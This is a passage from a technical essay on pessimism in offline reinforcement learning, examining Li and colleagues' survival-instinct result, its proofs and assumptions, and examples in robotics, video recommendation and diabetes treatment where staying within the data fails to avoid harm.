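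A grid world illustrates the difference. The true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recorded behaviour was far from optimal and did not cover the whole grid. Recorded episodes ended early if the agent touched the lava and otherwise ran to full length. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely, even beyond the normal length of an episode.

Li and colleagues trained agents on these recordings with zero, random and reversed rewards, using an algorithm called PEVI. It works backwards from the end of the task, computing the value of each action from the values of the states that follow. PEVI is pessimistic because it starts from very low values and, at every step, subtracts a count-based penalty like the one in the two-action bandit. PEVI produced the same policy with all three wrong rewards, and that policy reached the key, whereas the cloned policy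 failed.

Because of the low starting values, PEVI gives the lowest return to any trajectory shorter than a full episode. The recordings that end in lava are short, so the agent avoids lava, even though the reversed reward for touching it is +1. The recordings that reach the key are the longest, so the agent's preference for long trajectories leads it to the key, even though the reversed reward for touching it is −1.

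Pessimism explains only why the agent prefers to continue. Its success also depends on the recordings, in which the agents that continued longest were the ones that had found the key. Li and colleagues note in an appendix that this may not hold for a task of fixed length, because an agent that wanders may last as long as one that reaches the goal. They suggest ending such a task with an extra step that only agents at the goal can take.

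### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

The staircase example depended on a particular floor. For the general result, Li and colleagues use a property they call admissibility, which starts from the fact that, for any dataset, many reward functions agree with the labels on every supported pair and differ elsewhere. In the staircase example, these functions all give −1 for staying and for going, but the reward in B could be anything and the dataset would look the same.

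An algorithm is R-admissible if, with high probability, its learned policy does nearly as well as every well-covered policy under every reward function that equals r̃ on the support and lies between −R and 1 outside it. A policy is well covered if it visits no state-action pair more often than some fixed multiple of that pair's frequency in the data. "Nearly as well" means that the shortfall shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

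Suppose that B is wonderful under one of the reward functions and terrible under another. Staying in A is covered, so under this requirement the learned policy has to match it under both functions. The learned policy need not match a policy that goes to B and acts there under either function, because that policy is not covered. Going to B would fall far short of staying if B were terrible, so an admissible algorithm has to keep the robot in A.

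A larger R means more pessimism, because it allows worse rewards outside the data. With R = 2, a robot that stays in B loses at worst 2 at every later step, for a total of −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20, which is the floor in the first row of the table.

### From admissibility to the constraint

The proof applies admissibility to one reward function, r̃ − λc_μ, which is the data reward minus a penalty of λ for every unsupported step. Let π̂ be the learned policy, π† the policy that earns the most data reward without ever leaving the support, and ε the small shortfall that admissibility allows. A simplified version of the argument has four steps.

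1. On the support c_μ is zero, so the new reward equals r̃. Outside the support it is at least −1 − λ, because the labels lie between −1 and 1. It therefore belongs to the set of reward functions above if R is at least 1 + λ.
2. Since π† never pays the charge, its return under the new reward is the same as under r̃. Admissibility then gives V_r̃(π̂) − λV_c(π̂) ≥ V_r̃(π†) − ε.
3. Rearranging, λV_c(π̂) ≤ V_r̃(π̂) − V_r̃(π†) + ε.
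4. Two returns under labels between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2 / (1 − γ). Therefore V_c(π̂) ≤ (2 / (1 − γ) + ε) / λ.

For example, with γ = 0.9, λ = 2,000 and enough data to make ε negligible, the expected discounted number of unsupported steps is at most 20 / 2,000 = 0.01. The second step also shows that π̂ earns almost as much data reward as π†, because the penalty λc_μ can only lower the left-hand side. The learned policy therefore nearly solves the constrained problem. The algorithm never computes λ or c_μ, and it does well under r̃ − λc_μ only because it has to do well under every reward function consistent with the data.

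Li and colleagues' own proof replaces the crude figure of 2 / (1 − γ) with a sensitivity function, κ(δ). This is the most extra data reward that a policy could gain if its total cost could be as high as δ instead of zero. Their bound is

V_c(π̂) ≤ δ + κ(δ) + o(1)

where o(1) stands for an error that vanishes as the dataset grows. For the bound to hold, the algorithm must be R-admissible with R = K/δ + 2, where K is any upper limit on κ. A tighter limit on leaving the data therefore requires more pessimism.

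### How much pessimism is sufficient

Li and colleagues prove that ATAC and PSPI are R-admissible when the critic's values can range at least as far as ±R / (1 − γ). In the experiments, the labels were between −1 and 1 and the critic's values could reach ±2 / (1 − γ), which corresponds to R = 2. This range satisfies the theorem's condition when every label is zero, because no policy can then gain anything by leaving the data and K is zero. The range does not satisfy the condition if a policy could earn more data reward by leaving, which may well be the case under random or reversed labels.

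The difference can change what the robot does. If "go" led through four recorded steps, each labelled +1, before the recording stopped, going would be worth about −9.7. The robot would then leave the data despite the floor of −20, because the gain comes early and the later loss is discounted.

Someone who doesn't know κ can still meet the condition by assuming its largest possible value, 2 / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this gives R = 20,002 and a floor of about −2 million, compared with −200 in the experiments. The error bound for ATAC grows in proportion to the range of values and shrinks with the cube root of the number of recorded steps, so keeping the same bound with a floor 10,000 times lower would take about a trillion times as much data. Li and colleagues say that they were not trying to prove tight bounds, and far less data would presumably be enough in practice. Still, the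 theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for why any particular hopper stayed upright, since several did so with much less pessimism than the proof requires.

### What the safety guarantee bounds

Li and colleagues call the following inequality a safety guarantee. It holds with high probability over the draw of the dataset:

(1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Prob(the agent has visited a state outside supp(μ) by step t) ≤ ι

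The sum is over all steps t ≥ 0, supp(μ) is the data support, and ι = δ + κ(δ) + o(1), as in the bound on V_c. The inequality follows from that bound because the expected number of unsupported steps up to time t is at least the probability of having taken one.

The left-hand side can be read as the probability that the agent leaves the support before the episode ends, if the episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, such an episode lasts about a hundred steps on average, so the guarantee is much stronger for early departures than for late ones.

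If ι is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the chance that the agent has left the support by step 100 is at most 0.01 / 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 per cent. But a policy that always first left the support at step 459 would also satisfy the inequality. The hopper's episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so even an ι this small would not limit the chance that the agent leaves the support in the second half of a full episode.

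The discount makes a large difference here. Li and colleagues used 0.998 for the robot-arm tasks, where episodes last up to 500 steps. With the same ι, the chance of leaving the data by the end of such an episode would again be at most 2.7 per cent.

The result also has a version for undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, H. There, the probability of leaving the support at any point in the episode is at most ι, which is much easier to interpret. The proof is also simpler. Total data reward always lies between −H and H, so the agent can gain at most 2H by taking an unsupported step, and a single penalty of 2H + 1 outweighs that. No fixed penalty can do this in an endless discounted task, because the agent can delay leaving the support until discounting has shrunk the penalty almost to zero.

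Both versions bound the probability of leaving the data support, and ι contains no measure of damage. If the recordings include states in which people get hurt, an agent can visit those states and still satisfy the guarantee. Li and colleagues describe offline learning as intrinsically safe on the condition that the data cover only safe states and that some safe policy can stay among them. That condition is the only part of the argument that concerns harm, and somebody has to establish it separately.

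### The nine algorithms with proofs

Li and colleagues prove admissibility for nine algorithms, some with and some without a learned model of the environment.

| Form of pessimism | Without a learned model | With a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Training against an adversary | ATAC, PSPI | ARMOR, CPPO |
| Penalties on poorly covered actions | VI-LCB | MOPO |
| Excluding rare actions | PPI, PQI | MOReL |

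ARMOR and CPPO train the policy to perform well in the worst of the models that fit the data reasonably well. CPPO defines the worst model as the one in which the policy gets the least reward, while ARMOR defines it by comparing the policy's reward with that of a reference policy. Like PEVI, VI-LCB starts from very low values and subtracts a count-based penalty.

PPI and PQI multiply an action's value by zero if its estimated frequency in the data falls below a threshold. Zero is the lowest possible value when rewards can't be negative. With labels of −1, zero would be the highest value available, as in the last row of the staircase table, and would attract the agent to rare actions. Several of the original analyses assumed that rewards or values are never negative, so Li and colleagues made small changes to some of the algorithms before proving them admissible.

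Of the five algorithms in the benchmark experiments, only ATAC and PSPI are on the list. Li and colleagues give no proof for IQL, CQL, Decision Transformer or PEVI, the algorithm in the grid world. These four may still have a survival instinct, since Li and colleagues say that their list is incomplete, and they suggest that IQL can sometimes be pessimistic enough to do well with wrong rewards. But the evidence for these four is only experimental, and CQL's frequent falls on the walker2d data are a reason not to assume that the theorem covers it. MOPO, MOReL, ARMOR and CPPO have proofs, but Li and colleagues ran no benchmark experiments with them and name model-based algorithms as a subject for further work.

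### What the proofs assume

Besides sufficient pessimism, the result about staying within the data depends on several assumptions:

- The labels lie between −1 and 1.
- At least one policy can stay within the support indefinitely. Li and colleagues obtain this by assuming that the data cover everything the best policy under the true reward would do.
- The best policy that stays within the support is well covered, in the sense used for admissibility.
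- κ(δ) shrinks to zero as δ does. This always holds in tasks of fixed length, but it can fail in endless ones, where a policy may collect better rewards for a very long time before it leaves the data.
- For ATAC, the data must also come from running one or more policies from the task's usual starting states.

The second assumption is that some policy can stay within the data for long. If the supervisor had stopped every recording after a few minutes, wherever the robot was, there might be no such policy, and the constrained problem would have no solution. Li and colleagues need the further assumption of positive data bias to show that a policy learned from wrong labels also earns a high true reward.

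The nine proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, so that the algorithm can keep a table with a separate value for each state-action pair. But a hopper's joint angles and motor commands are continuous, and the agents in the experiments used neural networks. Jiang and Xie explain why results for tables don't automatically extend to networks. In most of machine learning, a learner that can represent the correct function is off to a good start, but in reinforcement learning this is often not enough, even when the data has good coverage.

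Bellman completeness, a common stronger assumption, requires that the learner can represent the training targets that result from any estimates it might hold. The proofs for ATAC and PSPI rely on this assumption. A table with an independently adjustable entry for every state-action pair satisfies it if the entries can range widely enough. A network of fixed size may not be able to fit some targets, and the errors can then build up from one round of training to the next.

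The proofs also assume that the algorithm finds the policy its pessimistic objective favours. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a policy that survives may be hard to find in practice. For example, the algorithm has to carry the low value of the states beyond the time-out back through as many as 500 steps to reject the failed attempts on robot-arm tasks with random or reversed labels. At a discount of 0.99, less than 1 per cent of a penalty at the end of a 500-step attempt would reach the first step, compared with about 37 per cent at the 0.998 that Li and colleagues used.

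## How the training data came to leave out the harm

Pessimism keeps an agent close to the behavior in its data, whatever that behavior is. The hoppers stayed upright because, in their recordings, almost the only way to keep going for long was to stay upright. This was true because the designers of the simulated task had decided when an episode ends, and Li and colleagues had then edited the recordings.

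### How bad outcomes drop out of a recording

The hopper data left out harm mainly because of an automatic stopping rule. The simulator ends an episode when the body drops below a certain height, when it tilts too far, or when any joint moves too fast, so the dataset doesn't record what a hopper does after it falls.

When data come from real machines or patients, a person often stops the episode. On their project page, Li and colleagues mention interventions for safety, where a supervisor steps in before something breaks, and interventions for performance, where somebody resets a robot that is clearly making no progress, to save time for collecting data. A time-out automates the second kind. Restricting who may act can also keep harm out of the data. If a hospital lets only qualified clinicians treat patients, its records contain few of the treatments a novice might try. Finally, someone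 can delete the bad steps afterwards, as Li and colleagues did with a set of safety benchmarks.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data*, a workshop version of the work by Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), calls the result a human bias. That seems the better name, because each of these routes depends on someone deciding what is worth recording.

Not all of those decisions concern harm. Time-outs and resets remove useless behaviour, but they don't remove the behaviour of a robot that reaches its parcel quickly by shoving people aside. The routes also differ in whether the harm still happens. A supervisor who halts the delivery robot at the top step prevents a fall, while a filter only keeps the fall out of the dataset. The hoppers in hopper-medium lasted 457 steps on average, so many of them fell. Li and colleagues count it as an advantage that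 only the recordings need to be safe, not the behaviour policy, and in a simulator an unsafe policy does no harm.

### Positive data bias

Clearing harm out of the data is not enough to make an agent do well with wrong labels. For that, the policies that stay inside the data must also earn a high true reward, which is the property that Li and colleagues call positive data bias. They define a data distribution μ as 1/ε-positively biased, with respect to a class R̃ of possible data rewards, if for every δ ≥ 0

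max over r̃ in R̃, max over π in Π(r̃, δ), of [ V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ] ≤ ε + O(δ)

Here π* is the best policy under the true reward r. Π(r̃, δ) is the set of policies that solve the constrained problem to within δ, meaning they earn nearly as much data reward as the best policy inside the support and rarely leave that support. O(δ) is an error that shrinks in proportion to δ.

ε is the gap between the best true return and the true return of the worst policy that a pessimistic agent might learn from the most misleading labels in the class. If ε is zero, the bias is infinite, and no labels in the class can lower the agent's true return.

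Suppose the delivery robot's best policy has a true return of 10, and its data cover three complete routes with returns of 10, 9.5 and 9. If the class includes labels that favour each route, ε and the bias are both 1. Suppose the data also include recordings of the robot parked at its charger all day, with a return of 0. Labels with the wrong sign can then make parking the best plan the data cover, so ε rises to 10 and the bias falls to 0.1.

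The measure rates the parked robot as low as a crash with the same return, even though the parked robot harms nobody. Harm affects the measure only to the extent that the true reward accounts for it. If the true reward is the number of parcels delivered, a dataset in which every route involves knocking people over can have infinite positive bias.

Li and colleagues combine this with the result about staying inside the support to show that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most ε + O(ι), where ι is the small quantity in their safety guarantee. They call offline learning "doubly robust" because either correct labels or a positively biased dataset is enough to learn a good policy.

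### Three sufficient conditions

The definition is hard to check directly because it involves every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem. Li and colleagues therefore prove that meeting any one of three more concrete conditions is enough to satisfy it.

One is that the labels are wrong in a way that leaves the ranking of policies alone. Attach any number h(s) to each state, such as the robot's closeness to the depot, and let the labels be

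r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. Whatever h adds at one step it takes away at the next, so over an endless trajectory the return changes by −h(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. If the labels match this form to within ε₁ on the data support, the data are (1 − γ) / (2ε₁)-positively biased, even if the labels are much further off elsewhere. At γ = 0.99, labels that are wrong by 0.001 per step can cost at most 2 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.2, when the best possible return is 100.

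This does little to explain the hoppers, because labels of zero take this form only if every policy that stays within the data earns the same true return.

Another sufficient condition is that the data come from an optimal policy. Everything in the support is then optimal, and the bias is infinite whatever the labels. A slightly worse expert also suffices, with ε equal to the expert's shortfall, provided that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Skilled people may not meet this condition. An operator might drive the robot well but swing it close to the edge once in a thousand visits to the landing. A clone would copy that mistake about as rarely as the operator made it. For a pessimistic agent, however, the swerve is a supported action, and with enough records of it, reversed labels could make the agent take it every time.

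The condition that fits the hopper is length bias. It requires any policy that rarely leaves the support to be nearly optimal:

V_c(π) ≤ δ implies V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ (ε′ + O(δ)) / (1 − γ)

Li and colleagues give two rules for stopping a recording that would bring this about:

- Stop when the reward drops well below its maximum, so that R_max − r(s, a) ≤ ε′ for every recorded pair.
- Stop before any action that throws away much of what the best policy could still earn, so that V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ ε′ for every recorded pair. V* is the value of the state under the best policy, and Q* is the value of taking action a first. (The formal statement has these two terms the wrong way round, which any action would satisfy, but the proof has them in this order.)

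They say that these conditions hold for the grid world data and for all the hopper and walker2d data except the medium-replay sets. Under a strict reading, the grid world data satisfies neither condition. Of its 500 recordings, 400 step into the lava, which lowers the true reward by a full point, and the other 100 go to the key. Behavior cloning copies the majority of the recordings and earns −1.19, while PEVI earns 0.92, the best possible score, whichever reward labels it is given.

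A looser condition, also in the appendix, covers this case. It requires only that the actions that keep the agent within the data be good. Stepping into the lava is a bad action, but no recording continues from there, so an agent that does it is bound to leave the data. The hopper is similar, because its recordings include the moment it loses its balance but little of what follows.

### Why the hopper data have length bias

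Li and colleagues plot the length of each recording against its score. On hopper-medium, the score is almost proportional to the length. This is probably because the medium hopper moves nearly as well as the expert hopper, and its main fault is that it falls. The medium hopper earns an average of about 0.097 points per step, and the expert earns about 0.112.

The medium halfcheetah does poorly because it runs slowly, but its episodes never end early, so every recording is 1,000 steps long. A preference for longer trajectories therefore cannot separate fast recordings from slow ones.

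If length bias explains the results, an agent trained on wrong labels should score roughly what the recorded robot would have scored if it had kept going for all 1,000 steps. That figure is the average recorded score divided by the average episode length, times 1,000.

| Dataset | Average score | Average steps | Projected score | ATAC with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 457 | 97 | 91.5 to 94.0 |
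| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 840 | 74 | 72.7 to 76.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 197 | 76 | 48.1 to 77.2 |
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 22 | 54 | 18.4 to 30.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 1,000 | 64 | 41.0 to 46.4 |

The projection is close for the two medium datasets, where a single policy generated the data and its main problem was falling. It is much too high for hopper-random, probably because an untrained hopper earns its few points by toppling forwards, which can't last long. For hopper-medium-replay and the halfcheetah, it gives only the upper part of the range or misses it entirely, as expected when an agent can survive in several ways.

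A strong correlation between length and score does not prove length bias, because the condition concerns policies, and a policy can join the first half of one recording to the second half of another. Suppose one delivery robot idles all morning and works all afternoon, another does the opposite, and both are at the depot at noon. Every full-day recording then shows half a day's deliveries, but an agent could idle all day without leaving the support of the data.

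Li and colleagues' version of length bias for fixed-length tasks requires only that every full-length recording is near-optimal. This version is sound for data from one behaviour policy, because any full-length run of supported steps could have been recorded. It can fail when the data come from a mixture of policies, as in the medium-replay datasets, and it does fail for the two robots.

### Estimating the bias from trained agents

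Nobody can search all the policies in the definition, so Li and colleagues' measure, computed from agents trained on wrong labels, stands in for 1/ε, where ε is a fraction of the best possible return. The measure is the best possible return divided by the gap between that return and the agents' worst result. Using 100 again as the best score is consistent with the two datasets they mark as infinitely biased (hopper-expert and walker2d-expert). The measure for ATAC is then 100 / (100 − 72.7) ≈ 3.7 on walker2d-medium, compared with 11.8 on hopper-medium.

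CQL gives 1.6 and 1.0 for the same two datasets. The recordings are identical, so the difference from the earlier estimates must come from the algorithm. A low estimate may therefore only mean that the algorithm failed for some other reason. A high estimate can make the data look better than they are, because it covers only three sets of labels and the policies that the training runs happened to find, while the definition covers the worst case.

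The estimate is also a poor guide to safety. For PSPI's hoppers on hopper-medium-replay, which stayed up but hardly moved, it is only 1.4.

### The deleted falls

The project page describes the hopper data as safe because each recording ends when the hopper is "about to fall". The original D4RL recordings include one more step, in which the hopper crosses one of the limits, together with a terminal flag that marks the end of the episode. The description is true of the data used with wrong labels only because Li and colleagues deleted these steps from the hopper and walker2d datasets.

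At a flagged step, the algorithm's training target is the reward alone, which in effect gives everything afterwards a value of zero. The data now effectively include an absorbing state, which the agent enters and never leaves. The agent could then, as Li and colleagues put it, "stay within support by falling".

Under the reversed labels, falling at once incurs a far smaller total penalty than staying upright. If the data includes the flagged fall, even a pessimistic agent should therefore fall, because the rule against leaving the data's support doesn't forbid it.

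Once that step is gone, the data contain no action in the state just before the fall, so the algorithm has to supply a value. Li and colleagues used a floor of −200 for labels of −1, which makes a step into that state worth −1 + 0.99 × (−200) = −199. Staying upright is worth −100, so it is now a much better choice, as staying in the corridor was for the robot at the staircase.

The deletion removes at most one step per recording, about 0.2 per cent of hopper-medium, yet by this arithmetic it reverses what the agent ought to do. It matters less for the other labels. If the fall were left in, falling and staying up would tie at 0 under zero labels, and random labels would still favour staying up.

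An obvious test is to train on reversed labels with the falls left in, but that combination is not among the five that Li and colleagues ran. They ran the opposite one, with the true reward and the falls removed:

| Algorithm | walker2d-medium, falls kept | walker2d-medium, falls removed | hopper-medium, falls kept | hopper-medium, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
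| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 94.5 | 87.2 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 57.4 | 43.0 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 85.0 | 46.3 |

ATAC hardly needs examples of falls in its training data to learn to avoid falling. This fits the theory, since a gap in the data deters a sufficiently pessimistic agent from falling just as effectively as a recorded fall does.

CQL collapsed on walker2d-medium even with correct reward labels, so its failures there cannot be blamed on wrong rewards alone. With the falls removed from the data, IQL did worse on walker2d-medium with the true reward than with any of the wrong ones, which gave scores between 53.3 and 72.0. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable without terminal signals, because the slowly updated copy of the network that supplies the targets has no fixed values to anchor it.

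The deletion helps ATAC and PSPI, because surviving in the remaining data means staying upright, but it hurts CQL and IQL by removing something they apparently needed to learn at all.

### Flags for success

In the robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues instead added terminal flags to successful attempts. These flags give the data an absorbing state at the goal, and without them the recordings would generally lack positive bias.

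Reversing the labels shows how much the flag contributes. Suppose that a failed attempt collects the maximum label of 1 at each of its 500 steps. With the discount of 0.998, those labels are worth about 316. If training pushes the value of the state after the time-out to the floor of −1,000, the discounted loss is about 368, and the failed attempt is worth −51 overall. A successful attempt is never worth less than zero, because the flag fixes the value of everything after it at zero. The agent should therefore finish the task, even though every label rewards it for taking longer.

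The margin is fairly narrow. With a floor of −500, the failed attempt would be worth about 132, more than an arm could collect by succeeding within 100 steps.

The results are striking because zero, random and reversed rewards contain no instruction to stay upright or insert the peg. But the people preparing the data knew which endings were good. They kept a flag on the successes and removed the flagged falls, and a pessimistic algorithm assigns very different values to those two kinds of ending.

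### What "intrinsically safe" requires

Li and colleagues claim that offline learning is "intrinsically safe" and state this as Corollary 2. If the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within the data's support, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the labels. They consider both conditions mild, partly because anyone can meet the first by filtering out unsafe states after the data are collected.

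Filtering the data to meet the first condition can violate the second. If the delivery robot brushed against somebody on every recorded trip through the narrow corridor, deleting those steps leaves no complete trip in the data. Unless the robot can remain indefinitely in some state the data still cover, no policy stays within the support, and the corollary can't be used to predict what the agent will do.

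Like the result it follows from, the corollary requires enough pessimism. The project page's heading "Offline RL is safe RL" is too broad without that qualification, because the CQL-trained walkers fell.

If both conditions are met and the algorithm is pessimistic enough, the conclusion follows almost immediately, because an agent that stays among safe states is safe. The hard part is deciding which states are safe, and the algorithm doesn't do that. For the hopper, the task's designers decided it by setting three limits. The limit on joint speed can end an episode while the hopper is still upright, so a pessimistic agent has the same reason to avoid moving a joint too fast as it has to avoid falling. The halfcheetah has no such limits, so if it landed on its back, the recording would continue and a pessimistic agent would have no reason to avoid lying there.

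Suppose the hopper's floor were padded, so that falls did no damage, and hard landings while upright damaged its leg instead. The stopping rule and the recordings would not change, so the agent would still avoid falls and would still land as hard as the hopper does in the recordings. By the counterfactual test, its caution is support-based, and any connection with harm comes from the person who chose the limits.

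Learning from one-sided data is attractive because, as Li and colleagues point out, nobody would need to collect hateful speech to train a system not to produce it, or injure patients to teach a medical agent what to avoid. But someone still has to recognise hateful speech to leave it out, and a clinician has to know when to step in. Their judgement about harm determines which data are included instead of being recorded as a label.

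A judgement about harm is harder to check when someone makes it by deleting steps from the dataset than when they record it in a cost label. A cost label shows what its author considered harmful, so a later user can dispute or correct it. Deleted steps leave only a gap, which looks the same whether somebody removed the steps for safety or nobody ever tried the action. Li and colleagues ask people who publish datasets to document how they collected and cleaned them. For data of this kind, that documentation is the only place where the judgement about harm would appear.

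## When staying within the data does not avoid harm

Deleting the falls helped the hopper because the deleted steps were the harmful ones. But a dataset can contain harmful actions that nobody removed, or lack safe ones. In both cases a pessimistic agent stays within its data, as the theory predicts, and people may be worse off.

### Four combinations of coverage and harm

An action is either inside or outside the data support, and either harmful or harmless. The table shows which kind of caution rules out each combination.

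| | Harmful action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the data support | Only harm-based caution rules it out | Neither rules it out |
| Outside the data support | Both rule it out | Only support-based caution rules it out |

The edited hopper data contain no falls, so staying within the data and avoiding harm both rule out falling. Most of the data show ordinary hopping, which both kinds of caution allow. A hopper that stays upright after training on these data therefore gives no evidence of which kind of caution it has.

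Harm-based caution needs a signal that an action is harmful. If nobody recorded the action, the signal has to come from outside the dataset, for example from a map on which an engineer has marked the stairs. The main advantage of support-based caution is that it would keep the agent away from unrecorded actions even without such a signal.

### A hazard where the robot can park

In the earlier staircase example, the robot kept away from the top step, state B, because every recording stopped there. Suppose instead that the supervisor keeps recording after the robots reach B. Some robots park there, and people coming upstairs trip over them. The labels reflect only complaints from the offices along the corridor, so each step in the corridor is still labeled −1, but remaining at B is labeled 0.

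Staying at B forever is now worth 0. Going to B is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, and staying in the corridor is worth −10 as before, so the robot goes to B and stays there. Lowering the floor for unrecorded states would make no difference, because B is now recorded. The cost c_μ is zero at every step, so the robot satisfies the constraint, and Li and colleagues' safety guarantee holds.

Pessimism still offers some protection while records of B are scarce. Suppose the algorithm subtracts a penalty of 5/√n from each step at B, where n is the number of times a robot remains there in the data, and that the corridor has so many records that its penalties are negligible. With 25 records the penalty is 1, so remaining at B is worth −10, going there is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, and the two choices tie. With more than 25 records the robot goes to B. Each of those records might show another person tripping,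 so in this example the robot could start going to B because more accidents have been recorded there.

If the label for remaining at B were below −1, going would be the worse choice once the penalty is small. Someone would have to notice the accidents and enter that label.

### A door that nobody used

Another version of the example uses the original recordings, which stop at B, but adds a side door from the corridor to a safe courtyard. No recorded robot ever used the door, so the algorithm has to supply its value. If going through the door has a reward of −1, like every other step, and the algorithm assigns the floor of −20 to everything afterwards, the door is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19. The robot stays because staying is worth −10.

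Then the corridor fills with smoke. If nobody changes the labels, the robot's calculation doesn't change. Suppose an engineer lowers the label for staying from −1 to −5 and retrains the robot. Staying is now worth −50, but the floor depends on the lowest label and falls to −100. Even if the label for stepping through the door remains −1, the door is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91. Lowering the value of the corridor therefore also lowers the value of the door, and the robot still stays. To get it out, the engineer would need recordings of robots using the door.

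This is how pessimism is meant to work. Steier notes that a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value of those regions might be high. Jiang and Xie explain that the usual guarantees compare the agent only with policies that the data cover well. A robot that stays in the smoke can therefore satisfy those guarantees.

Records alone can't show how often this happens, because they contain no outcomes for actions that nobody took. Researchers can estimate it better by studying actions that appear only rarely in the records, or by using a simulator that can compute how those rare actions would have turned out.

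### Recommending what is already popular

Video recommendation is an example of the second approach. The action is a video to recommend, and the behaviour policy is whatever recommender was running when the logs were made. The logs cover only popular categories well.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, argue that conservatism makes popular content still more dominant. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer.) They used MOPO, which penalises uncertainty in a learned model of users' reactions. When they increased the weight on this penalty on the KuaiRec dataset, a larger share of recommendations came from the most popular categories, which contain 80 per cent of the items in the training data.

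The reward per video also rose. A more conservative recommender was better at choosing videos the user would watch now, but it kept choosing from the same few categories, and the simulated users left sooner.

Gao and colleagues had unusually good data for testing this. In KuaiRec, 1,411 people had watched all 3,327 test videos, so the simulator could give the true viewing time for any recommendation, however rare in the training logs. For the second dataset, KuaiRand, they filled in users' preferences from about 1.2 million random recommendations. A simulated session ended after 30 videos, or earlier if the recommender repeated a category within a few rounds. The table compares MOPO with MBPO, which has no penalty for uncertainty, and with Gao and colleagues' own method, DORL.

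| Dataset and method | Reward per video | Videos per session | Total reward | Share from popular categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, MBPO | 0.770 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36% |
| KuaiRec, MOPO | 0.892 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48% |
| KuaiRec, DORL | 0.767 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 38% |
| KuaiRand, MBPO | 0.431 | 25.3 | 10.9 | 31% |
| KuaiRand, MOPO | 0.437 | 25.0 | 10.9 | 34% |
| KuaiRand, DORL | 0.428 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 30% |

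On KuaiRec, the penalty increased the share of popular categories by 12 percentage points and shortened sessions by almost three videos. The effect on KuaiRand was slight. The penalty did not change the total reward by much on either dataset, because better individual choices made up for the shorter sessions.

DORL keeps the penalty for uncertainty but adds another for states in which the old recommender nearly always chose the same few items. This steers the agent towards states where the logged choices were more varied. On KuaiRec, its total reward was about 80 per cent higher than MOPO's. It still recommended popular categories slightly more often than MBPO did, so most of its advantage over MBPO probably comes from spacing the categories out, which the quitting rule rewards.

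Methods without conservatism can also produce popularity bias. On KuaiRec, two simple methods without offline pessimism took more than 80 per cent of their recommendations from popular categories. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) averaged 39 per cent, with a standard deviation as large as that average.

The harm is also milder than a fall down the stairs, but some evidence suggests it is real. In logs from a video app and a music service, Gao and colleagues found that people who saw or heard more repetition on one day were less likely to return the next. They compared people with similar levels of activity, since heavy users encounter more repetition and also return more often. This is still a correlation, and bored users may differ from others in ways the logs don't record.

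*DARLR* (2025) uses the same measure of popular-category domination and a similar quitting rule. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) builds on DORL's added penalty but argues that its reliance on a fixed set of logs limits how well it captures long-term effects. How harmful repetition appears in these experiments therefore depends on a quitting rule the researchers chose, and real users may be more patient.

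### Diabetes records full of unchanged prescriptions

Medical records provide a higher-stakes example, in which the better action is often rare. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) trained agents on 1.3 million visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit the doctor could leave the prescription unchanged, raise or lower a dose, or start one of ten kinds of drug.

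Doctors left treatment unchanged at 64 per cent of all visits and at 51 per cent of visits where the patient's long-term blood sugar was above the 7 per cent target. Some of those decisions were surely right, but Nambiar and colleagues suggest that many reflect clinical inertia, where a doctor lacks the time or expertise to step up treatment. If so, harmful undertreatment is well within the support of the data.

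The reward labels in this study were sensible. The agent received 1 for reaching the target and lost 2 for an episode of severe low blood sugar and 4 for a complication or death. The researchers trained CQL with different values of α, the weight on its conservative penalty. They also tried resampling the records so that all 13 options appeared equally often. For comparison, they trained DDQN, a form of Q-learning with no conservative penalty.

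| Agent | Agrees with the doctor | Steps up treatment above target | Follows the age rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | 98.1% |
| CQL, α = 1.0 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 98.7% |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 98.4% |
| CQL, resampled | 41.3% | 76.1% | 93.1% |
| DDQN | 1.5% | 97.5% | 93.1% |

The third column gives the share of above-target visits at which the agent recommended a higher dose or a new drug. The age rule is a clinical guideline against starting sulphonylureas, a class of diabetes drug, in patients over 70.

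With α at 1.0, CQL stepped up treatment slightly less often than the doctors did, even though its reward favoured reaching the target. Lowering α to 0.5 hardly changed the rate (39.9 per cent), but lowering it to 0.1 raised the rate to 57.5 per cent. All these agents learned from the same visits and labels, so the difference comes from the strength of the conservatism.

Stepping up treatment more often isn't always better. DDQN stepped it up almost every time, and its estimated outcomes were much worse than CQL's. But among the CQL agents, the estimated return rose from 3.7 at α = 1.0 to 5.5 at α = 0.1 and 5.7 with resampling. These estimates come from reweighting recorded outcomes, not from treating patients on the agents' advice. Nambiar and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this kind of evaluation and suggest asking clinicians to rate the recommendations.

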